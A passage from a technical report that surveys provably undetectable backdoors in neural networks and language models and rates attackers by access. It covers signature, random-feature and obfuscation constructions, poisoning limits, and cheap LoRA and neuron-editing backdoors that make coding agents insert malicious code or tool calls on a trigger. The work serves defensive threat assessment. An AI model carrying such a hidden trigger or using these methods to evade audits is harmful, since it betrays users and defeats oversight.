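Fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place. Ordinary inputs always fail the signature check, so in most natural versions of the construction, gradient descent (the usual training method) doesn't change the weights that perform the check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can protect an entire network by making three copies of it that vote on the answer. A small change to any one weight can't alter the vote, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning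 had no effect, which makes this protection less useful to an attacker.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction from 2022 applies to a particular kind of model. Random Fourier features is a method that passes the input through a layer of cosines with random settings and then learns how much weight to give each one:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

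Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution (the bell curve), and each $b_i$ is a random shift. Training determines only the weights $w_i$.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $g_i\cdot s$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. A cosine repeats after a full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Adding $s$ to the input therefore reverses every cosine:

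$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+s)+b_i)\bigr)\approx-\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)$$

When every term in the sum changes sign, so does the total, and the model gives the opposite answer. This works for any input that isn't extremely close to the boundary between the two answers.

The trainer does everything else honestly, using the agreed data and algorithm. Along the secret direction, the vectors $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Along any other direction, they look like ordinary normal random numbers.

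Telling these vectors from honestly generated ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. A fast solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on this belief.

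The proof shows that any test that could tell the two kinds of model apart could also be used to solve that problem. Given vectors of unknown origin, anyone could train a model with them and run the test on it, and the result would show where the vectors came from. The second step of training is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal whether the trainer planted a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar attack on a layer of random ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves few of the input's coordinates. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA, and its difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture, which holds that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. This version can change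 answers only from negative to positive.

A trainer who planted the backdoor could still give a customer cryptographic proof of having run the right algorithm on the right data, because the attack only requires control of the random numbers used in training. To rule it out, the customer would also have to provide those numbers or check where they came from. The attack therefore uses much less than a full trainer's access, so someone with less access might also be able to carry it out.

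The random-feature backdoor is easy to copy. The trigger is always the same vector $s$, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can subtract one from the other to recover $s$ and use it on any input. The backdoor also depends on the random layer staying unchanged. In most networks, training changes all the initially random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

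### Undetectable but not always useful

An undetectable backdoor gives an attacker little advantage if outsiders can do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise this objection to the cosine construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that someone who doesn't know the secret vector can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

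Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the opposite, and wrote that their change to the input was far smaller than naturally occurring adversarial examples require. Bogdanov and colleagues don't spell out the outsider's method, but the formula suggests why one might exist. Moving the input by a distance of one in any direction typically changes each $g_i\cdot x$ by about one, which is enough to scramble the cosines, and the secret vector is at least twice that long. An outsider with the weights can also choose the direction.

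Because of this criticism, a rating should record both whether a tester can find the backdoor and how much more the key holder can do than everyone else. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is hidden, or the signature construction, where outsiders can't find even one triggered input.

### A secret vector that the first layer cancels

Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own backdoor, published in July 2026, with this comparison in mind. It works on deep networks that meet three conditions:

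- The first layer is a matrix of normal random numbers that training never changes. It compresses an input of $n$ numbers into a smaller number, $m$.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They can't turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one. The distortion factor measures how far they depart from scaling all differences equally.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

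The trainer begins by choosing a secret vector $z$, with each entry $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They then sample the first layer $A$ to go with it. For each row of $A$, the trainer first decides what the row's product with $z$ will be, choosing a number extremely close to zero. They then draw the rest of the row at random in the usual way, subject to that product. The result is a matrix that looks random but nearly cancels $z$:

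$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, so the backdoor lets the key holder change every number in the input with almost no effect on the output. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change to the input has a large effect.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength as a ratio. They divide the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can find between two different inputs by the largest one that the key holder ever gets from adding $z$ to an input. A strength above 1 means the key holder can make two inputs produce closer outputs than any efficient outsider can.

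Their main theorem has two parts. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

and the strength is at least of the order of

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\times\text{distortion}}$$

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any tester can have, even with unlimited computing power. Hiding the backdoor therefore requires no unproved assumption, unlike in the 2022 constructions. The backdoor's strength still depends on the assumption that lattice problems are hard, because an outsider with unlimited time could find $z$ by trying every possibility.

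### A worked example

Suppose the input has $n = 5{,}000$ numbers and the first layer compresses it to $m = 50$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{5{,}000}}=0.1$$

A tester with an advantage of 0.1 wins the detection game 55% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable only up to that advantage, which is a weaker guarantee than in the 2022 definition, where a tester's advantage must be negligible.

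An efficient test can get close to this limit by summing the squares of the first layer's entries. In an honest layer with 250,000 entries, the total averages 250,000 and typically varies by about 700. Cancelling $z$ removes a little variation from each row, so a backdoored layer's total averages about 50 less. That difference is too small to detect in a single model. But across 800 models that the same trainer had backdoored separately, the combined shortfall would be about 40,000, twice the normal variation of 20,000. A trainer with many customers is therefore easier to catch than one with a single target, if the customers pool their models.

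The strength before the distortion factor is

$$\frac{2^{100}}{\sqrt{5{,}000\times 50}}\approx\frac{1.3\times10^{30}}{500}\approx 10^{27}$$

The strength of a real network would be much lower than this number, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 7 or 16 significant digits and rounding would hide differences this small. Distortion can also quickly reduce the strength that the theorem guarantees. The units in these networks, called leaky ReLUs, commonly shrink negative numbers to a hundredth of their size, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. In this example, the theorem would still guarantee a strength of about 25 for a network with 13 layers but nothing useful for one with 14, although the backdoor might still work in the deeper network.

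### What the secret vector can do

The key holder can alter an input while keeping the model's output nearly identical, but can't choose that output. If the bank's model rejects an application, it will almost certainly reject the altered version too. The attack is better suited to systems that compare inputs, such as one that turns pictures into lists of numbers and treats pictures with similar lists as a match. The key holder could make a visibly different picture that still matches the original.

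Bogdanov and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They trained a network with a frozen first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the three conditions don't prevent useful learning. Changing each pixel by one shade would barely be visible, so they scaled up the secret vector before adding it. To leave room for it, they made the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The network then produced much more similar outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version than for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

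At this size, however, the theorem guarantees very little. With $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, the distance formula gives 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1, even before distortion. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, but doesn't test whether it can be both strong and hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for later work.

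Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how well outsiders could do against a single layer on its own. With 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, the best of three search methods found vectors that the layer shrank to between 0.03 and 0.13. The layer shrank the planted vector to less than a billionth, roughly 200 to 400 million times smaller than the outsiders' best result. This cancellation is more exact than the proof of hiding permits for layers of this size. Bogdanov and colleagues think such layers may still be impossible to detect efficiently, but they haven't proved it.

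A trainer could also use the secret $z$ honestly, to prove that they made a model, since nobody else could efficiently have found it. Revealing $z$ would give the backdoor to everyone who saw it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince people that the trainer knows $z$ without revealing it.

### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

None of these white-box results covers a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand.

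Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored model doesn't behave the same as an honest one on every input, so this guarantee isn't enough by itself. They also use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that looks random.

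The trainer converts the network into a logic circuit, then chooses a secret seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a string $t$. The trainer adds a check to the circuit that an input passes only if it contains a valid signature and a seed that the generator stretches into $t$. Finally, the trainer obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network.

If $t$ were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, because a generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most one in $2^{128}$ of the possible strings. The check could then never pass, so the circuit would behave exactly like the honest one, and their obfuscated versions would be indistinguishable. Since nobody can efficiently tell a generated $t$ from a random one, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from the honest one either. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the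 2022 construction.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, since text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed and a signature. The attacker rewrites a prompt to carry the hidden trigger, and the model then answers as a different, malicious model would.

The construction requires the honest trainer to obfuscate their models too. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this kind of obfuscation and judged its guarantee too weak to hide a backdoor from a white-box tester. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an honest model as one that is also obfuscated. They argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for a large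 network, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as "purely theoretical". A customer could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model, whereas refusing every model with random weights would rule out nearly all models.

### Undetectable compared with what?

Each proof depends on a choice of reference model. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) wanted to backdoor ordinary pretrained image classifiers, whose weights don't come from a known random distribution. There was therefore no obvious collection of honest models to compare with, so the researchers made one by adding random noise to the original weights. If the noise is small enough, every noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, and a detector that flagged a noisy copy would be flagging a clean model.

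Their attack adds the same kind of noise plus a faint signal in a secret direction, and they prove that finding the signal is as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at least 93% for all three architectures they tried. Across three datasets, three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points, and a customer who knew how well the original performed could notice the larger drops. A customer who had the original weights could see immediately that someone had changed them.

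| Construction | Reference model | What the tester can see | What the proof of hiding assumes | Can an observer reuse the trigger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random cosines (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One layer of random cosines | All weights | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
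| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, obfuscated | All weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist | No |
| Noisy weights (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifier with added noise | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes |
| Cancelled vector (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep network with a frozen random first layer | All weights | Nothing, but only up to a small advantage | Yes |

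A full trainer who only lets customers query a classifier should get the highest rating for avoiding detection, because the signature construction works on any classifier. The rating for a trainer who releases weights should depend on the type of model. The company's coding assistant is a language model that nobody obfuscated, and its developer presumably trained every layer, so none of the white-box proofs applies to it. A better detector might therefore find a backdoor in it, but a clean result from today's detectors doesn't prove that there is none. Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both recommend more work on defences that neutralise a backdoor without having to find it.

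The proofs also cover only what a tester can learn from the model. A trainer who plants an undetectable backdoor still has to create a key, store it and give someone a way to use it. Investigators could find the key on a server, notice that the trainer can't account for its random numbers, or hear about the scheme from an employee.

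## Finding the least access that an undetectable backdoor needs

No known undetectable backdoor needs all of a full trainer's access. To rate attackers with less access, a defender needs to know which installation channels can hide a backdoor.

The attacker's secret is a trigger rule, which determines which inputs activate the backdoor. If the rule is a single fixed phrase, a defender who discovers the phrase can block it. If the rule matches endless different inputs, the attacker can replace every trigger that a defender blocks. Ideally for the attacker, triggers would work like digital signatures, which nobody else can forge even after seeing many valid ones.

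### Labels can't protect the rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an attacker can't get this protection through labels alone. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker uses a secret rule to label the training examples, giving the malicious answer to every input that the rule counts as a trigger. Nothing else in the training depends on the rule.
2. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives the malicious answer to nearly all triggers and to almost nothing else. Running the model on an input then shows whether the input is a trigger.
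3. Training has therefore turned labelled examples into a program that applies the rule, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule.

Suppose the backdoor misses a share $m$ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share $f$ of other inputs. If a share $p$ of all inputs are triggers, the error rate of a copy made this way is

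$$mp + f(1-p)$$

With 5% of triggers missed, 2% false alarms and one input in ten a trigger, the copy is wrong on 2.3% of inputs.

An attacker who works only through labels can therefore install only rules that a defender could also learn. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check is, a model can't learn it from poisoned labels either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender who can see the full input can read a key in the prompt, and could learn a key in the weights from the same labels the model learned it from.

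The proof applies to any attacker who uses this channel, whatever their job, so a full trainer who only poisons labels can hide a backdoor no better than a contributor who does the same. It also covers Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who flips preference ratings, because anyone with labelled examples of the rule could produce the same ratings. It doesn't cover a rule that sits outside the model, such as a remote service that checks signatures. A defender would have to block that by controlling the system's network connections.

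### An easy rule and a hard one

The paper tests the argument on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker held 16 secret weights. An input $x$ was a trigger if

$$(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all the weights were random.

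The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned the same starting model, on equally many examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. These were the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers:

| Secret rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
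| Sixteen random weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

Each score is the average of accuracy on triggers and accuracy on other inputs, so chance is 0.5. Attack success rate alone would have been misleading, because with the hard rule, one model gave the hostile answer to 30% of new triggers but also to 30% of inputs that weren't triggers. The last column shows that the models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

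With lists of only 16 numbers, the hard rule was not cryptographically hard. Rules of this form are as hard as the lattice problems behind modern encryption only when the lists are much longer. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails for both sides at this size, but a better algorithm might succeed.

The defender also scored within 0.02 of the attacker on three published attacks. The defender scored 0.84 to the attacker's 0.86 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.80 to 0.79 when it was a writing style, and 0.88 to 0.90 when it was a statistical pattern of words. Those attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but a defender with enough examples still learned their rules.

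Getting the examples is the hard part. The theorem covers how to reconstruct a rule, but not how to detect a backdoor or find a first trigger. Another experiment used rules that required several chosen strings to appear together. The defender used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, then labelled them by observing the model's behavior. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. An attacker can therefore hide even a rule that would be easy to learn, in practice, by keeping its triggers rare.

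The proof also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret, so it doesn't apply to some clean-label attacks, such as Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. No known poisoning attack uses such inputs to get cryptographic protection, but nobody has proved that this is impossible. A ranking should therefore treat the dirty-label contributor as unable to hide a rule cryptographically and leave the question open for the clean-label contributor.

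### Random numbers are enough for some models

Goldwasser and colleagues' random-cosine attack and Bogdanov and colleagues' cancelled-vector attack need control only of the random numbers used in training. The argument about labels doesn't apply to them, because the trainer has more than examples labelled by the secret rule and uses the secret itself to draw the numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the random-cosine backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals the random numbers it used. The customer can instead supply the numbers, or have several servers generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. The trainer must then prove that it used those numbers, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Both remedies also require the customer to specify the training algorithm, so they don't help a customer who relies on the trainer's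 expertise to choose it.

The attacker may not need to train the model. Someone who writes the random number generator in a training library could in principle plant the same backdoor in a model that somebody else trains honestly. The backdoor would be hidden from people who examined only the finished model, but an auditor could find it by reading the generator, because the code would have to contain the attacker's secret or fetch it.

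### Editing only the weights

A weight holder comes too late to choose the random numbers. Choudhary and colleagues' attack on image classifiers needs only the finished weights, and it changes only the last layers, which turn a picture's features into a score for each class. Each of these scores depends on a list of weights $w$, which the attacker replaces with

$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, and $s$ is a secret direction that involves only a few features. The random number $\xi$ is different for each class, and the attacker gives the largest to the target class. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes a picture's features along $s$, which raises the target class's score the most.

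The reference model is the original with the noise but without the signal, $w+\eta$. Telling the two apart is a sparse PCA problem, which computer scientists believe is hard only when the signal is weak enough, meaning that

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\quad\text{is far below}\quad k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\xi$, $\tau^2$ is the variance of each entry of the noise, $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $s$, $d$ is the length of each vector and $t$ is the number of vectors.

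The attack succeeded more often on the first dataset, CIFAR-10, than on house numbers (SVHN) or German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each cell gives the clean accuracy before and after the edit, then the attack success rate:

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% → 74.1%; 99.5% | 86.8% → 78.3%; 93.5% | 97.5% → 97.3%; 99.6% |
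| SVHN | 91.1% → 85.2%; 75.5% | 94.3% → 85.2%; 80.4% | 96.9% → 95.5%; 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 88.7% → 80.8%; 75.0% | 94.4% → 87.4%; 60.8% | 98.0% → 97.6%; 70.8% |

These accuracy losses cast doubt on the claim of undetectability. Accuracy fell by up to 9.1 percentage points, and nearly all of that loss came from the backdoor, since adding the noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points. A tester who knows the reference model's accuracy could notice a 9.1-point drop without solving sparse PCA.

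The explanation is probably that the signal in the experiments was far too strong for the proof to apply. For ResNet-18, with $k=22$, $d=512$ and $t=10$, the right-hand side of the condition is about 17, while the experiments used signal-to-noise ratios between roughly 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the condition concerns what happens as layers get wider, and that their ratios don't grow faster than $k$ from one architecture to another. But three architectures are too few to establish such a trend, and an attacker can take little reassurance from the theorem about the networks in the experiments.

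The detector results are inconclusive. Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy ones in each of the nine settings. FeatureRE had an average advantage of 0.01, but mostly because it flagged either every model or none. UNICORN averaged 0.21 and reached 0.50 in two settings. The researchers didn't build a detector for their own attack because, they argue, their theorem already rules out a good one. The signals are strong enough that someone should try to build one.

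Low accuracy is the best clue that such a model has a backdoor, but fine-tuning can restore the accuracy without removing the backdoor. One pass over a few hundred clean pictures raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on SVHN from 85.2% to 92.9%. Twenty passes cut the attack success rate for that model to 3.1%, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed above 99% for the other two architectures.

### Who has the original?

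A defender who holds the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. If the signal were as weak as the proof requires, the difference would look like harmless noise. Even that would be a good reason to reject the file, since an honest distributor has no obvious reason to add it. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the defender could probably also find the secret direction. The squared size of the signal in each list of weights was on average at least 18 times that of the noise, so the differences would nearly all lie along that direction.

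Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference model only needs to be free of backdoors. This is a fair reply if the detector must never flag a harmless model. But a download site could refuse every model whose weights contain unexplained noise, and it would turn away few honest publishers.

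Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, so it adds little that looks unusual. Their claim that it is undetectable is a conjecture, and it covers only cases where no clean model is available for comparison. The attacker inserts an extra layer before training and merges it into the output layer afterwards, so the attack as described needs a trainer's access, even though the result looks like a small weight edit.

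The availability of a clean original separates a weight holder from a full trainer more clearly than the mathematics does. If someone tampers with a model after an honest company trains it, the company still has a clean copy, and anyone who can get that copy's checksum from the company can detect the change. If the company itself planted the backdoor during training, there may never have been a clean copy, and the backdoored model would match the company's checksum.

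### Hiding the triggers instead

An attacker can also leave signs of tampering in the weights and still prevent anyone from showing what the backdoor does. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 for transformers, the type of network behind language models, by building cryptographic functions into the weights. Eggen and colleagues explain that no efficient tester can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with all the weights, but that the construction isn't fully undetectable. An expert might notice the unusual structure in the weights, but red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, wouldn't find the backdoor.

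That result concerns testers who have to find a trigger themselves. A defender who watches a running model has an easier job, because the attacker eventually sends one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest model and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. A random draw from those inputs picks the trigger.
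3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the honest model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the honest model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

It matters that the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick any two models that disagree on one input and call either one honest, and the defender would have no basis for telling which one was backdoored.

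One defence is to train several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and reject any input on which most of them disagree with the suspect. Each sample must be small enough that it probably includes none of the inputs on which the two models differ. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 answers has at most a one-in-five chance of including such an input.

With unlimited computing time, a defender can almost always win this game if $\varepsilon$ is far below one over the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn models of that type. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the result applies only to backdoors that change far fewer than one answer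 in 7 billion. A backdoor triggered by a long random passphrase would easily be that rare.

Computing time is the bigger obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a type of model, an efficient defence exists for that type. Some types are even easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree, for example, answers by following a chain of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check whether the chain for the given input is suspiciously long. But if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general logic circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks. The attacker can change the circuit's answer to a single input and then obfuscate the circuit, leaving an efficient defender able to do only negligibly better than guessing.

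This impossibility result is more useful for a ranking than the defences are, because it holds even when the attacker has to accept a random trigger. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the defences may not carry over to them. The impossibility result does require the attacker to write the whole model, which someone who only supplies labels can't do. ARC adds that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two circuits apart, so information about how a model was made might restore the defence. It would therefore be a mistake to give a full trainer who hands over complete training records the same rating as one who hands over only weights.

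### Channels and what they hide

Among the backdoors proven undetectable to someone who has all the weights, the random-number attacks need the least access, but they work only on models with a random layer that training doesn't change. For a language model like the one the company downloaded, the closest threat is Draguns and colleagues' construction, which hides the triggers but may not hide the tampering.

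| Installation channel | Least access needed | What is hidden | From whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Contributor who sets labels | The trigger rule, while examples are scarce | Defenders with too few labelled triggers |
| Inputs optimised against the trigger | Contributor with some knowledge of the model | No proof either way | No proof either way |
| Random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues) | Whoever generates the numbers | That a backdoor exists | Testers with all the weights, for a few types of model |
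| Weights, with a faint signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Weight holder | Whether a change is a backdoor or noise | Efficient testers, if the signal is far weaker than in the experiments |
| Weights, with built-in cryptography (Draguns and colleagues) | Weight holder | Which inputs are triggers | Efficient testers with all the weights |
| An added signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Someone who can add parts to the model | That a backdoor exists | Efficient testers who can only query the model |
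| The whole model, obfuscated (Christiano and colleagues) | Someone who supplies the whole model | Whether a given input is the trigger | Efficient defenders with the full model |
| A key in the prompt or settings | Whoever writes them | Nothing | Nobody who can read them |
| An outside service | Whoever runs the service | The trigger rule | Anyone who examines only the model |

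## Rating a weight holder: edits to a finished model

A weight holder starts with a model that someone else has trained. They can read every weight, run the model as often as they like, change it and pass it on. They can't choose the data, code or random numbers used to train it. The security firm Synacktiv describes a similar attacker, who downloads and modifies the weights but has no access to the training pipeline. The company with the coding assistant might get this attacker's model from a hijacked download page or as a free variant of a well-known model.

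The attacker can train the model a little further on poisoned examples, attach a small add-on called an adapter, or edit specific weights directly. Adapters usually come from further training too, but they can reach the user as a separate file, which changes what the user can inspect.

### Further training on a small poisoned set

A model that already writes good code needs few examples to learn one harmful behavior. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* gives a first-hand account of training a coding model to behave as if its instructions contained an extra line telling it to add a malicious script to any web page it writes. The training took fewer than 100 example instructions and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

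In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). She is a security lecturer in Manchester and an advocate for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, a machine-written summary that credits The Register, says the backdoor took ten training examples and allowed an attacker to run code remotely. These figures are good evidence that the attack is cheap, but a rating also needs the attack success rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

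Vendor announcements deserve more caution. In October 2026, Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models. An AI assistant drafted the Datatech Times article *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) from the announcement and an editor checked it, so the article adds little independent evidence.

The same poisoned examples can put an attacker in different tiers, depending on who does the training. Minnich and colleagues, writing for Microsoft's security teams, warn about both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints for coding agents. An attacker who publishes a dataset has to hope that the model learns the backdoor when the company trains it. If the attacker trains the model instead and publishes the checkpoint, the company never sees the poisoned examples.

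A weight holder can also use more elaborate training. *Kerkoporta* (2026) fine-tunes coding agents on about 2,400 correctly solved tasks, then applies reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 more. It aims to produce an agent that makes a malicious tool call only when the trigger is present and otherwise does its job. This takes far less training than building the model did, and a small group could easily do it.

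### Adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 holds about 131,000. The publisher can share $A$ and $B$ as a separate file or add them into $W$ and share the whole model.

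In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to plant one backdoor in five open-weight models with between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters. The models fixed security bugs as asked, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, they also added a line, which in this demonstration only printed a harmless message. The trigger was the kernel code itself, so there was no secret word to search for.

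Most training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Many of the other examples showed the same bugs in other projects, including other operating systems, so that the models would learn a narrow trigger. Mada then tested each model on 941 prompts. All five added the line in all 613 kernel cases and in none of the other 328, and they always fixed the bug correctly. Mada had kept the files used in 463 of the kernel prompts out of the training set. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

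These results come from Mada's employer, AISLE, which sells security software that runs on the customer's choice of model and says it is working on detecting such backdoors. Every test gave the model a bug report and an instruction to patch the code, so the perfect scores may not hold for an agent in the middle of a long session.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* notes that the boundary between an adapter and its base model makes the adapter easier to inspect and remove. Merging the two erases that boundary. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) adds that backdoored adapters spread through merges and re-uploads, so the person who publishes the final model may not know it contains a backdoor.

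CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage method for detecting models backdoored in this way before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so this too is a vendor claim. A buyer should ask how often the method flags harmless adapters and whether it catches backdoors made differently from those used to develop it.

### Editing chosen weights

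An attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need poisoned data. In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted "handcrafted" backdoors in image classifiers by changing the weights directly, without retraining. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to 2020 and applies a version of it to language-model agents. The backdoor in this Microsoft study needed fewer than ten neurons.

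Their attack, Lazarus, uses the last of the model's feed-forward layers. For an internal state $h$, such a layer outputs a sum over its neurons:

$$\sum_{n} a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Here $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds, and $w_n$ is what it then adds to the model's state. Some neurons are dormant: switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. The attacker rewrites a few of these so that each stays inactive until the trigger appears and then pushes the model towards one token. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons, and a command that short can do real damage by downloading and running a longer program.

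The researchers also prove a limit on the side effects. Suppose that switching off the chosen neurons shifts the model's ordinary predictions by an average of $\kappa$, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). Under the theorem's conditions, the average total variation distance between the original and edited predictions is at most

$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon$$

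where the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. In two of the three models tested, $\kappa$ stayed below 0.001 even for 128 neurons, which gives a bound of about 2.2%. The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker planned for, and it assumes that a simple linear test on $h$ can separate those from triggered ones. In practice, the version built straight from the proof sometimes disturbed ordinary predictions badly. A few hundred steps of training on the edited neurons alone fixed this.

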